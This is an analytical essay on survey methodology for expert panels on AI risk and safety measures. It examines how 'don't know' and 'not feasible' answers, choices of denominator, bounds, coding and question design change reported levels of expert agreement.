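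This format works less well for an expert who knows nothing about a risk. Such an expert would naturally put 20 points on each level, but an analyst will read that as a 20% chance of catastrophe. If nine experts each put 5 points on "catastrophic" and a tenth, who has no idea, puts 20 there, the panel's average is (9 × 5 + 20) / 10 = 6.5%. It would have been 5% if the tenth had been able to answer "don't know". Screening by expertise makes such cases rarer, but it can't help if the whole field is ignorant.

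An average distribution also doesn't show whether experts were uncertain or disagreed. If half the panel is sure the harm will be negligible and the other half is sure it will be catastrophic, the average is the same as if everyone gave each outcome a 50% chance. Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply in the probability they gave to catastrophe, so some of the spread in the average distributions comes from disagreement between experts who may each have been fairly confident.

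The study came closest to addressing feasibility by asking experts to estimate severity in two scenarios, one in which organisations carry on as usual and one in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against the risks. The average estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was 21.5% in the first scenario and about 12% in the second. The researchers deliberately kept the second scenario vague, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. They also couldn't tell whether the risks that fell furthest were easier to reduce or had started higher.

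An expert who thought that no mitigation would work could only show it by making the two distributions similar. The numbers would look the same if the expert thought that mitigations exist but companies will neglect them. In the comments on AI systems that pursue their own goals, one participant objected that "we have no unified theory" of how such goals arise or how to mitigate them. That would have been a good reason to choose "not feasible" if the survey had offered that option.

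The least successful item in the study was on AI welfare, which concerns whether AI systems can suffer and how people should treat them if so. The severity scale listed ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss and damage to democracy, all concerning people, their property or the environment. Experts were told to adapt the column for human and civil rights to AI systems, which many found difficult. Similarly, the seven possible answers to the questions on who was vulnerable included AI developers, users and regulators but not AI systems. On responsibility, experts disagreed about whether the harm in question was to AI systems or to people.

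Experts gave AI welfare low risk ratings. One commented that the risk was almost certainly nothing (a probability of more than 99.999%), but that in the remaining cases the suffering might be far greater than that of all the animals in factory farms. Participants had only 100 points to distribute, so this view rounds to 100 for "negligible". Several others explained that their ratings reflected confusion about the framing. Saeri and colleagues therefore left AI welfare out of their main figures and warned readers not to conclude that experts thought it unimportant. They could do so only because participants had written comments, without which it would have looked as if experts had considered the risk and dismissed it.

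### Feasibility as a question of its own

O'Brien and colleagues came closest to separating the chance that something works from its value if it does. Respondents rated two statements about each research area from 1 to 5. The one on importance was that solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage). The one on tractability was that about $10 million of extra funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied the two average ratings to score how promising each area was, out of 25.

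This resembles p × E, the chance that a measure works multiplied by its benefit if it does. Importance corresponds fairly well to E, because respondents rated it assuming that someone solves the problems. Tractability measures how much difference more money would make, which is not the same as p. That difference can be small because a problem is nearly hopeless, because $10 million is too little or because others have already solved most of the problem. A mature safeguard could therefore get a low tractability rating.

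Another problem with multiplying agreement ratings is that the product can't be zero on a scale that starts at 1. A method with no chance of success has an expected benefit of zero, however valuable it would be if it worked. Yet an area rated 5 for importance still scores 5 × 1 = 5 when everyone strongly disagrees that funding would help. An area rated 5 for importance and 2 for tractability scores 10, and one rated 3 for both scores 9, although few funders would treat the two as nearly equal.

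The separate ratings for importance and tractability are more useful than the score. O'Brien and colleagues identified eight areas that respondents considered highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. Some were in security engineering, such as controlling access to models and protecting the supply chain for AI hardware and software. Others involved understanding what happens inside a model, including how to extract knowledge stored in it. The researchers suggested larger programmes lasting several years for both kinds of area. If experts had been forced to choose between giving a rating and answering "not feasible", the results might not have shown that they considered these areas highly important.

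*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, examined the feasibility and desirability of 11 categories of legal and policy measures. A panel of 24 US-based experts took part in three Delphi rounds in January and February 2025. The experts were unsure about the feasibility and desirability of most categories, and by the end they had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most of them.

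New technical evidence is unlikely to explain that change, since the study took no more than two months. The experts may have found each other's objections convincing, or they may have been reacting to politics, as a new US administration took office that January. In a group of 24, a few people changing their minds can noticeably shift the result. But because the experts rated feasibility and desirability separately, one who came to doubt that a measure was feasible could lower that rating and still call the measure desirable.

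Mandatory audits were among the least promising categories in the RAND study, along with mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may develop or use AI. Less than two years earlier, all but one of the 51 experts in the 2023 survey had agreed that companies should commission outside audits before releasing powerful models. These results are compatible, since many experts may want companies to have their models audited but doubt that a government could make them do it. A regulator who had seen only the 2023 figure would probably have expected an audit law to be much less contentious than the RAND panel did.

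In a study of laws, doubts about the feasibility of audits could reflect either political resistance or a lack of reliable tests. Romanosky and colleagues draw mainly political conclusions. They consider comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years and recommend measures that don't depend on the federal government, such as programmes for disclosing risks and legal protection for researchers who look for them. That advice is useful to a policymaker in Washington, but someone deciding whether the European Union should require a measure, or whether to fund research on it, would need a separate rating of technical feasibility.

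| Survey | Experts | How experts could show missing knowledge | Effect on the results | What remained unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schuett and colleagues, on company practices | 51 of 92 invited | "I don't know"; 20 of 50 statements optional | Averages exclude "I don't know"; percentages include it | Whether weak support meant undesirable or infeasible |
| Schuett and colleagues, on thresholds | 166 of 379 invited | "I don't know"; all 98 statements optional; comments | Answers per statement fell from about 160 to about 112 | Whether experts considered thresholds suitable at all |
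| Saeri and colleagues, on risks | 272, with 34 to 163 per risk | Choice of fields; spread of probabilities; "Don't know" on vulnerability and responsibility; comments | A different panel for each risk; AI welfare left out of the main figures | Which mitigations are feasible |
| O'Brien and colleagues, on research areas | 53 of 515 invited | Choice of fields; skipping; "I don't know"; separate tractability rating | Areas with two or fewer ratings dropped | Whether low tractability meant hard, expensive or nearly solved |
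| Romanosky and colleagues, on laws and policies | 24, all US-based | Separate judgement of feasibility | Doubts about feasibility grew over three rounds | How far the views of 24 people represent the field |

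## How the choice of analysis changes the result

Suppose that 76 experts rate a safety measure. Forty agree that it works, 10 are neutral, 10 disagree, 10 answer "I don't know" and 6 answer "not feasible". Agreement is 53% if the analyst counts all 76 experts, 61% if she excludes those who answered "I don't know", and 67% if she also excludes those who answered "not feasible".

| Denominator | Agreement | Question it answers |
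| --- | --- | --- |
| All 76 experts | 40/76 = 52.6% | How much of the whole panel endorsed the measure? |
| The 66 who did not answer "I don't know" | 40/66 = 60.6% | Of the experts who took a position, how many endorsed it? |
| The 60 who gave a rating | 40/60 = 66.7% | Of the experts who rated its effect, how many rated it favourably? |

A regulator who wants to know how much support is on record would calculate the percentage from all 76 respondents. But that percentage depends heavily on whom the researchers invited. If they added 24 election scholars who had never heard of the measure and all ticked "I don't know", agreement would fall from 52.6% to 40%, although nobody had changed their mind. Leaving out the "I don't know" answers avoids this problem while still counting "not feasible" as a reason not to endorse the measure.

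Agreement among the 60 raters comes closest to showing how useful experts think the measure would be if it worked. However, it can rise because experts have become more pessimistic. If five of the ten experts who disagree lost faith in the science and switched to "not feasible", agreement would rise from 66.7% (40/60) to 72.7% (40/55).

The choice can also reverse a ranking. Suppose 44 of the 76 experts endorse a second measure and the other 32 are neutral or disagree. None of them answered "I don't know", so agreement is 57.9% whichever denominator the analyst uses. The second measure ranks above the original if she counts everyone, but below it if she leaves out the "I don't know" answers.

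Political pollsters routinely drop undecided voters. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, discuss a *New York Times* poll from summer 2024 in which 49% of respondents favoured Donald Trump, 41% favoured Joe Biden, and 10% didn't know or refused to answer. Dropping that 10% raises Trump's share to 49/90, or 54.4%, a majority he didn't have among all respondents.

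Uuk and colleagues subtracted the share of "not feasible" answers from 100% and reported that at least 91% of experts thought each measure technically feasible. The same subtraction gives 92.1% (70 of 76) for the invented measure, but 10 of those 70 experts answered "don't know". Only 60 of the 76 (78.9%) gave a rating, and some of them may also have doubted the measure's feasibility, since the instructions told them to assume good execution. A figure like 91% is therefore an upper limit on the share of experts who considered a measure feasible.

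### How much the undecided could change

Instead of settling on one denominator, an analyst can work out how far the missing opinions could move the result. The economist Charles Manski began the formal study of such worst-case bounds in 1989, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). The calculation splits the panel in two:

agreement = a × s + u × (1 − s)

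Here s is the share of experts who took a position (66/76), a is the level of agreement among them (40/66), and u is the share of the undecided who would agree if they took a position. The survey provides a and s but not u, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If "not feasible" counts as not agreeing, agreement is between 40/76 (52.6%) and 50/76 (65.8%). The gap of 13.2 percentage points equals the share of "I don't know" answers.

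The 66.7% from the table is outside these bounds because it leaves out the six experts who answered "not feasible", while the bounds include them. An analyst who only wants to know whether the measure would help if it worked could treat those six as undecided, along with the other ten, which raises the upper bound to 56/76, or 73.7%.

Worst-case bounds are often too wide to be popular. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that the statistician William Cochran used them for surveys with missing data in 1953 but abandoned them because the results were often so conservative. Analysts can narrow the bounds by making assumptions. If they assume that between 30% and 70% of the undecided would agree, agreement with the invented measure lies between 43/76 and 47/76, or 56.6% and 61.8%. Anyone who rejects that assumption has to go back to the wider bounds.

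If an analyst must give a single number, Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint of the bounds, because it minimizes the largest possible error. For the invented measure, the midpoint is 59.2%, which can't be off by more than 6.6 points. Dropping the undecided gives 60.6%, which could be off by as much as 8 points.

The ten undecided experts are few compared with the people who never answered. Uuk and colleagues invited 303 experts, and 76 completed the survey. If the invented measure had the same invitation list, agreement among all 303 could be anywhere from 13.2% (40/303) to 91.4% (277/303). Another 29 people started the survey but didn't finish it. The researchers left out their answers and suspected that the range of subjects had made some experts feel unequipped to answer. Those people might have ticked "I don't know" many times if they had carried on, so the answers of the 76 may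 understate how often experts didn't know.

### Missing answers and missing opinions

An analyst who drops the "I don't know" answers and presents 60.6% as the view of the whole panel assumes that the undecided would split like everyone else. This holds if the answers are missing completely at random, meaning that whether an expert answers is unrelated to her views or anything else about her. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) calls that condition implausible for people who don't take part in voluntary surveys, although survey designers commonly assume it.

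A weaker assumption is confusingly called "missing at random". It allows the chance of answering to depend on things the researchers recorded, such as an expert's field, but assumes that among experts who are alike in those things, it doesn't depend on their opinion. Suppose that among the 66 experts who took a position on the invented measure, 21 of the 28 non-technical experts (75%) and 19 of the 38 technical experts (50%) agree, and that eight of the ten undecided experts are non-technical. If the undecided experts in each group would split like their colleagues, six of the eight non-technical experts and one of the two technical experts would agree, bringing the total to 47 of 76, or 61.8%.

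Answers are missing not at random if the chance of answering depends on the hidden opinion itself, even among otherwise similar people. Naylor and O'Loughlin (2021), in *Who are the 'Don't Knows'?*, studied ten surveys from conflict-affected parts of the former Soviet Union, where respondents often answered "don't know" to avoid revealing what they thought. They found that many common treatments of missing data don't suit such answers. An employee of an AI company might similarly say "I don't know" rather than call her employer's favourite safeguard useless. If only two of the ten undecided experts would have agreed, the correct figure for the invented measure is 42/76, or 55.3%. We can't tell from the ratings whether this or 61.8% is closer to the truth, because both fit them perfectly.

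Imputation means filling in missing answers with estimates. It can work well if the answers exist. About a month before Slovenia's vote on independence in December 1990, a government survey asked 2,074 people whether they would take part and how they would vote. Staying at home counted as voting no, so every undecided person would end up counted as a yes or a no, and there was an answer to estimate. Based on the survey's counts, support could have been anywhere from 69% to 91%, depending on what the undecided did. *A multifaceted sensitivity analysis of the Slovenian public opinion survey data* found that estimates based on the missing-at-random assumption came close to the actual result.

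A scholar of elections who has never read about unlearning may have no opinion on it. In *Taking Don't Knows as Valid Responses*, Kroh (2006) argues that when a question doesn't apply to someone, imputation replaces a valid non-answer with a guess at what they would say if it did. For the scholar, that might mean estimating what she would think after reading the literature. But the panel already includes people who have read it, so adding her imputed answer makes the panel look larger without adding any knowledge. Kroh suggests repeatedly filling such gaps with random values instead, which keeps the respondent in the analysis without attributing a particular opinion to her.

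Imputation is even harder to justify for "not feasible" answers, because an expert who chooses that option has already given her judgement. An imputed rating would estimate how effective she would consider the measure if she thought it was feasible. That estimate would have to be based on ratings from other experts who didn't choose "not feasible", and they may differ from her in other ways too.

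### How far to trust the 2024 ranking

In Uuk and colleagues' survey of 76 experts, KYC screening (9%), unlearning (8%) and sharing safety cases (7%) drew the most "not feasible" answers. These percentages correspond to seven, six and five people, so one changed answer could create a tie. A confidence interval gives a rough idea of how much such small counts could vary by chance.

The usual formula works badly for rare answers. For one vote out of 76, it gives an interval from −1.2% to 3.9%, although a share can't be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this:

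(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of respondents, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For KYC screening, p is 7/76, or 0.092. The formula gives a centre of 0.112 and a margin of 0.066, so the interval runs from about 4.5% to 17.8%.

| Measure | Reported "not feasible" share | Inferred votes | 95% Wilson interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
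| KYC screening | 9% | 7 of 76 | 4.5% to 17.8% |
| Unlearning | 8% | 6 of 76 | 3.7% to 16.2% |
| Sharing safety cases | 7% | 5 of 76 | 2.8% to 14.5% |
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 1% | 1 of 76 | 0.2% to 7.1% |

The counts are inferred from rounded percentages on the assumption that each expert voted once, which may be wrong. Uuk and colleagues reported that 98% of experts considered third-party audits feasible, but no whole number out of 76 experts rounds to 98%. One "not feasible" vote leaves 98.7%, and two leave 97.4%. Perhaps the researchers pooled the four rows of the grid, which would make 304 answers per measure. In that case, 9% for KYC screening means 26 to 28 ticks, from anywhere between 7 and 28 experts. An analyst still couldn't use 304 as n, because ticks by the same person aren't independent.

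Overlapping intervals don't prove that experts doubt two measures equally, especially when the same people rated both. A better test counts only the experts who called one measure "not feasible" but not the other. If the single expert who doubted pre-deployment risk assessment also doubted KYC screening, six experts doubted only KYC screening and none doubted only the assessment. Chance would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time. If that expert didn't doubt KYC screening, the split is seven to one, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about 7% of the time. For KYC screening and safety cases, chance would produce a difference as large as the observed one at least half the time, however many experts doubted both.

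The order of the top three therefore means very little. There is some evidence that KYC screening drew more "not feasible" answers than the lowest-ranked measures, but it is weaker than it looks because, with 27 measures to compare, some were bound to come out well above others by chance.

The intervals also treat the panel as a random sample, which it isn't. Industry experts made up 17.2% of those invited but 7.9% of the respondents, and the researchers warn that they may have missed practical knowledge about feasibility. An analyst could give the industry answers more weight, but there are only six industry respondents. Dominitz and Manski also point out that weighting works only if the people who answer resemble those in the same group who don't.

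A larger panel would narrow the Wilson intervals but wouldn't remove this problem. In the *New York Times* poll, 1,532 people responded, about 1.4% of those the pollsters tried to reach. Dominitz and Manski calculated a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points for Trump's share, but the margin rose to 49.3 points when they allowed for any preferences among the people who hadn't responded.

### A code that looks like a rating

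Researchers have to turn ratings into numbers before averaging them, and answers such as "I don't know" need a code too. In their survey on thresholds, Schuett and colleagues coded the rating scale from −2 to 2 and "I don't know" as 5. If the analyst doesn't remove the fives before averaging, each one counts as agreement far stronger than the scale allows.

If "I don't know" answers are coded as 5 and included in the average, the result is (1 − d) × m + 5d, where m is the average of the real ratings and d is the share of "I don't know" answers. With m = 0.5 and d = 10%, the result is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.95, which makes mild support look like fairly clear agreement.

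The error grows with the number of people who answered "I don't know", so it raises the averages of the least understood items most. It can even make disagreement look like agreement. In the threshold survey, the statement that there should be a single threshold for training computation averaged −0.53, and 12.4% of answers to it were "I don't know". If those answers had been left in as fives, the average would have been about +0.16.

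The published results show that Schuett and colleagues did not treat "I don't know" answers, which were coded as 5, as ratings. The largest standard deviation they report, a measure of how spread out the answers are, is 0.97. If the fives had been included, the statement with the most "I don't know" answers (13.7%) would have had a standard deviation of at least 1.03, even if everyone else had strongly agreed.

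Numeric codes for "I don't know" can also distort percentages. If an analyst counts every code above zero as agreement, she would add the invented measure's ten "I don't know" answers to its 40 real endorsements and get 50/76, or 65.8%. This is the upper worst-case bound, so she would have unintentionally assumed that all ten respondents agreed. She can avoid this by storing "I don't know" as text, or by checking that no value lies outside the scale before she calculates anything.

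A check for impossible values won't catch "I don't know" answers coded as the midpoint, because the midpoint is a valid rating. *Measuring the effect of questionnaire design on rating responses* (Capecchi, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) mentions this coding as one of the ways researchers have interpreted the answer. If the 40 supporters of the invented measure all chose 1 and the 10 opponents all chose −1, the average of the 60 ratings is 0.5. Counting the ten "I don't know" answers as zeros lowers the average to 0.43, because it treats those ten people as if they had weighed the evidence and found it balanced.

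### Modelling the decision to answer

Liu and Wang (2016) note that statistical models for attitude surveys often treat "don't know" answers as missing at random, although this assumption may not hold. An alternative is to model both the decision to give a rating and the rating itself. Item response trees, which *IRTrees* (De Boeck and Partchev, 2012) describes in detail, divide an answer into a series of yes-or-no steps.

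For the 2024 questionnaire, a tree could have three steps: whether the expert feels able to judge the measure, whether she considers it feasible, and whether she agrees that it works. In the invented example, 66 of 76 experts pass the first step (86.8%), 60 of the 66 pass the second (90.9%), and 40 of the 60 agree (66.7%). Multiplying the three shares gives 52.6%, the share of the whole panel that agrees. *A psychometric modeling approach to fuzzy rating data* (2021) describes trees for rating scales in which people first decide whether to answer and then choose the direction and strength of their answer.

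The simplest version has two steps, giving a rating and agreeing. The analyst recodes each answer as a pair of digits. An expert who agrees with one measure, doesn't know about another and disagrees with a third becomes (1, 1), (0, blank) and (1, 0). The model then estimates the chance of a 1 at each step:

chance of a 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + β))

θ describes the person and β describes the measure, and both have separate values for each step. At the first step, θ is a person's general readiness to give ratings and β is how readily people rate that measure. If β is 1, an expert with an average θ of 0 has a 73% chance of giving a rating, and a hesitant one with a θ of −2 has a 27% chance.

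The model also estimates the correlation between people's readiness to give ratings and their tendency to agree. If hesitant experts are more sceptical about the measures they do rate, the model uses this correlation to account for answers that are missing not at random. De Boeck and Partchev give the example of ability tests, where examiners commonly count skipped questions as wrong or treat them as missing at random. A tree model lets examiners estimate whether weaker candidates skip more questions.

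To estimate such a correlation, the analyst needs many people who each rate many measures. The 2024 questionnaire could yield more than 8,000 answers from 76 experts, but the sample size for a correlation between two of the experts' traits would still be 76. If the estimate were 0.3 and the survey measured both traits perfectly, the 95% interval would run from 0.02 to 0.53 with 50 experts and from 0.16 to 0.43 with 170. The survey measures both traits imperfectly, so the actual intervals would be wider. Adding a feasibility step increases the uncertainty, because a measure's β at that step might depend on five or six "not feasible" answers.

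The assumption that each person has one general readiness to give ratings also fits poorly when a panel combines specialists from different fields. The analyst could model a separate readiness for each field, but would then have to estimate more traits from the same few people. For surveys that many people abandon partway through, such as the one on thresholds, the model also needs to distinguish questions that people skip from those they never reach, as De Boeck and Partchev do.

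CUB models take a different approach. The name stands for a combination of a uniform and a binomial distribution. The binomial part represents a person's considered view and the uniform part represents indecision, which makes every point on the scale equally likely. With m points on the scale, the chance of rating r is:

P(r) = π × b(r) + (1 − π) × 1/m

On a five-point scale, the considered part, b(r), is calculated as if the expert made four quick yes-or-no judgements about the measure and her rating was the number of positive ones plus one. In an example from *Analysis of Rating Data in the CUB class framework* (Zuccolotto and Manisera, 2022), each judgement has a 70% chance of being positive, so all four are positive 24% of the time (0.7⁴) and b(5) is 0.24. In the same example π is 0.6, which gives considered views a weight of 60% and indecision 40%. The chance of the highest rating is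 then 0.6 × 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.2, or about 22%.

*Modelling 'Don't Know' Responses in Rating Scales* (Manisera and Zuccolotto, 2014) treats "don't know" answers as additional indecision. The analyst first fits the model to the ratings alone, then multiplies π by the share of people who gave a rating. Suppose the 60 ratings of the invented measure gave a π of 0.6. Of the 70 experts who did not answer "not feasible", 60 gave a rating, so π falls to 0.6 × 60/70, or 0.51. The weight of indecision, 1 − π, rises from 0.40 to 0.49, while the 70% chance of a positive judgement stays the same.

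Spreading the "don't know" answers evenly across the five ratings assumes that people who give them find every rating equally acceptable. Since two of the five ratings express agreement, this method counts four of the ten undecided experts as supporters. Manisera and Zuccolotto argue that people with no opinion would choose at random if they had to answer, but respondents who tend to agree when in doubt would not choose at random. The assumption makes no sense for "not feasible", because an expert who ticks it is not indifferent between the ratings.

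Manisera and Zuccolotto tested the model on a question about globalisation from Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey, which had an average of 986 respondents per country across 27 countries. "Don't know" answers ranged from 4% in Belgium to 34% in Romania. Including them improved the model's fit by up to 4% in Belgium and up to 34% in Romania. But this is weak evidence for the model, because the researchers got these maximum improvements by spreading the "don't know" answers evenly across the scale, as the model assumes.

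Small panels make the estimates very uncertain. With 60 ratings and the values in the example, the 95% interval for the weight of indecision is roughly 0.1 to 0.7, using a standard approximation. Accounting for the "don't know" answers changed that weight by only 0.09, much less than the width of the interval. With about 840 ratings, as in a typical Eurobarometer country, the interval would be about 0.32 to 0.48.

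*Ordinal Data Models for No-Opinion Responses in Attitude Survey* (Iannario, Manisera and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to include respondents' characteristics. An analyst could use this to test whether experts outside a field are less decided about its measures, but would have to estimate even more parameters from the same ratings. Capecchi and colleagues studied a Bank of Italy question to which 50 of 635 people answered "don't know". They considered 50 too few to test the "don't know" version of the model properly.

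## Experiments on offering a "don't know" option

Some researchers model "don't know" answers by assuming that people without an opinion would pick a rating at random if they had to give one. The political scientist Philip Converse made this idea famous in 1964. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews the evidence for it. Interviewers asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people changed sides between interviews, so answers two years apart had correlations of only 0.3 to 0.5. Yet the overall split of opinion hardly changed, and answers four years apart usually correlated as strongly as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the correlations should have weakened with time.

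Converse proposed that some people have a fixed opinion on a question and the rest answer at random. Suppose 1,000 people are asked the same yes-or-no question in three interviews, and 400 of them have an opinion. In the second interview, about 300 of the other 600 will switch sides and about 300 will repeat their first answer by chance. In the third, the 300 who switched should answer at random again. The remaining 700 should be much more consistent, because 400 of them have a fixed opinion. Answers to a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business fitted this pattern almost perfectly, and answers to the other questions fitted it roughly.

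Christopher Achen and other critics blamed the questions instead. Someone with a stable but moderate view may agree with a vague statement one year and disagree the next, because neither answer quite fits. It was hard to tell from the interviews whether answers changed because the questions were vague or because respondents had no real opinion.

Other researchers asked about things on which almost nobody could have an opinion. Smith reports that 33% of a Cincinnati sample gave opinions on a law that George Bishop and colleagues had made up. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure bills, and 26% to 31% offered opinions. Many of these people did not answer at random. For example, one of the bills, the Monetary Control Act, dealt with bank regulation, but many people supported it because its name sounded like a plan to curb inflation.

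An expert who favours strict regulation could do the same with an unfamiliar safety measure, approving of it because it sounds strict. Her rating would be stable over time and consistent with her other answers, so an analyst looking for random noise would not notice that she knew nothing about the measure.

Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, experimented with three invented issues. They concluded that people give opinions on such issues largely because they feel pressure to answer, which comes from the wording of the question and from how interviewers handle "don't know", both of which researchers can change.

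### Two versions of one question

In a split-ballot experiment, researchers randomly divide a sample into groups and give each group a different version of a question. Because the division is random, the groups should otherwise be alike. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording is responsible.

The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, ran such an experiment in 1974 and repeated it in 1982. Interviewers asked half the sample whether local courts dealt too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals. They asked the other half the same question with an added phrase that let people say they didn't have enough information about the courts. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) reports the answers of about 740 people per version in each year. The last column of the table leaves out the "don't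 know" answers.

| Year and version | "Don't know" | "Not harshly enough", of everyone | "Not harshly enough", of those with an opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1974, standard | 6.8% | 77.9% | 83.6% |
| 1974, with the option | 29.0% | 60.3% | 84.9% |
| 1982, standard | 3.8% | 86.2% | 89.5% |
| 1982, with the option | 14.4% | 76.3% | 89.1% |

In 1974, offering a "don't know" option moved an extra 22.2% of the sample into "don't know" but barely changed the balance of opinion among everyone else. The share answering "not harshly enough" fell by 17.6 points, and the combined share for the other answers fell by 4.6. This implies that without the option, the people who moved would have split about 79 to 21, much like the rest of the sample, rather than evenly, as they would have if they had answered at random.

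That doesn't mean they knew anything about the courts. They may have relied on a general feeling that society was too soft on crime, just as others relied on general attitudes when asked about the Monetary Control Act. An unchanged split therefore shows that the lost answers weren't random, but not that they were informed.

### Two views of the option

Survey researchers who favour offering a "don't know" option think it removes meaningless answers. The psychologist Jon Krosnick argued that it encourages people to satisfice, or settle for an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. On this view, many people who tick "don't know" could have given a real opinion with a little more thought. Some results would help distinguish between the two views, while others would fit both.

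| Result | If the option removes meaningless answers | If the option lets people skip the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of "don't know" answers | Rises | Rises |
| People who choose the option | Mostly the poorly informed | Mostly those who find the question hard |
| Balance of the remaining opinions | Moves away from 50–50, especially among the poorly informed | Stays the same |
| Reliability of the remaining answers | Improves | Stays the same |
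| Later answers from people who chose the option | Close to random | About as meaningful as other people's |

Many studies have confirmed the findings in the first two rows. These findings don't show which view is right, because people who know little about a subject also find questions about it hard.

The evidence on reliability mostly favours Krosnick. *The Causes of No-Opinion Responses to Attitude Measures in Surveys* (Krosnick, 2002) reviews more than 20 experiments in which Schuman and Presser tested whether offering the option changed how people's attitudes related to each other. It did in only three, strengthening the relationship in two and weakening it in one. *No-Opinion Filters and Attitude Measurement Reliability* (McClendon and Alwin, 1993) reports split-ballot experiments in two telephone surveys in Akron, Ohio, where offering the option did not make answers more reliable.

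Krosnick's team described a programme to prevent oil spills and asked people whether they would pay extra tax for it, varying the amount at random. Fewer people were willing to pay when the amount was higher, and this effect was as large among people who weren't offered a no-opinion option as among those who were. If leaving out the option had led many people to answer at random, the effect should have been smaller in the group without it.

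But a result like this can easily miss a modest number of random answers. Suppose a higher price reduces support by 30 points among people who think about it. If a fifth of the sample answered at random, the reduction would be 24 points. Researchers would need nearly 9,000 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting that 6-point difference.

Mikael Gilljam and Donald Granberg, in a study Krosnick also reviews, tested the last row of the table more directly. They asked people three questions about building nuclear power plants and offered a no-opinion option only in the first, where 15% chose it. Only 3% and 4% failed to answer the other two. Among those who had first said they had no opinion, the two later answers correlated at 0.41, compared with 0.82 among everyone else. Those answers also correctly predicted 76% of their votes in a later referendum on nuclear power, compared with 94%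 for the others. These people had real leanings, but much weaker ones than the rest of the sample, a result that neither view predicted well.

### The same dispute online

Krosnick and colleagues (2002) advised against offering a no-opinion option, based on face-to-face and telephone interviews from around 1990, and many survey organisations followed their advice. In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) tested whether the advice still held for web surveys. They registered their hypotheses in advance and asked 4,810 American adults whether they supported or opposed eight policies. They offered a random half a "don't know" option.

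All respondents could skip questions. Those without a "don't know" option did so only 10 times out of 19,240, while those with it skipped or answered "don't know" 2,868 times (15%). Researchers who let experts leave rows blank therefore probably can't tell from the blanks who lacked an opinion. "Don't know" was most common on the two tax questions, at 38.5% for the estate tax and 20% for capital gains, and ranged from about 6% to 13% on the others.

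Across all eight policies, offering the option moved the balance of opinion away from 50–50 by an average of only one percentage point, which could easily be chance. That result supports Krosnick. However, some changes were larger among people who had answered at most one of five factual questions about politics correctly. They split almost evenly on keeping the estate tax without the option, but when it was offered, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. Their answers also moved by 5.6 points on an infrastructure bill and 7.2 points on abortion. All three shifts were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce fewer than one significant shift on average across eight questions. But on three other questions, their answers did not move in the predicted direction.

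The best-informed respondents also said "don't know" about 10 percentage points more often when it was offered. But on the questions where the poorly informed shifted most, the balance of opinion among the well informed hardly changed. So the option removed some guesses by people who didn't know the subject, while its main effect on people who did was that fewer of them gave an answer.

Among people who gave an opinion, those who could have answered "don't know" were also more confident in their answers, especially on the estate tax. After the eight policy questions, Elkjær and Wlezien repeated three of them, this time offering "don't know" only to people who hadn't had it before. One respondent who had first answered "don't know" and then had to choose a side said the new answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

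### Beside the scale or before it

Researchers can list "no opinion" next to the other answers, or first ask people whether they have an opinion and put the main question only to those who say yes. More people say they have no opinion when asked in a separate question, particularly if that question is strongly worded. Hippler and Schwarz (1988) suspected in *"No opinion"-filters* that a separate question discourages people from giving an opinion by making the task sound difficult.

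In one experiment, 320 students at the University of Illinois saw a statement about relations between Russia and America and said how many follow-up questions they expected. Students who saw only the statement expected 1.9 on average, and those with a "no opinion" box beside the answers expected 3.2. Students who had to say whether they had an opinion expected 4.8, and those who had to say whether they had thought enough about the issue to have one expected 7.4. From each group to the next, students also expected harder questions and were less sure they would know enough to answer.

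Hippler and Schwarz then telephoned 336 adults in Mannheim about the effect of horror videos on teenagers. When interviewers went straight to the question, 3% had no opinion. The figure was 7% when interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion, and 25% when they first asked whether people had thought much about the issue. The interviewers then asked everyone the main question anyway, and all 35 people who had said no to the first question gave an answer.

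Those answers weren't random, since only 3% of the 35 people chose "not at all harmful", and random choice among the four answers would give about 25%. But only 29% of them said "very harmful", compared with 56% of the other respondents. If the researchers had left these people out, as surveys with a separate opinion question normally do, they would have overestimated how worried the public was. The group is too small for precise estimates, but a strongly worded question can clearly remove an unrepresentative set of real opinions.

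Letting experts rate only the subjects they know, as Saeri and colleagues did, also puts a question before the rating scale. Modest experts may exclude themselves because they expect to be tested. The 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues put "not feasible" and "don't know" beside the scale, which should discourage fewer people from giving ratings.

### What people mean by the midpoint

A "don't know" option would be more useful if it drew people without opinions away from the midpoint. *Middle alternatives revisited* (Sturgis, Roberts and Smith, 2014) tested this in face-to-face interviews in Britain. In the first round, 3,113 people each answered one of three questions, about the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Interviewers asked everyone who chose "neither/nor" whether they had an opinion in the middle or no opinion.

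After the researchers sorted the unclear replies, 79% of midpoint answers on the European Commission were hidden "don't knows", as were 84% on nanotechnology and 69% on genetically modified food. Interviewers accepted "don't know" if people volunteered it, but it wasn't on the card that listed the answers.

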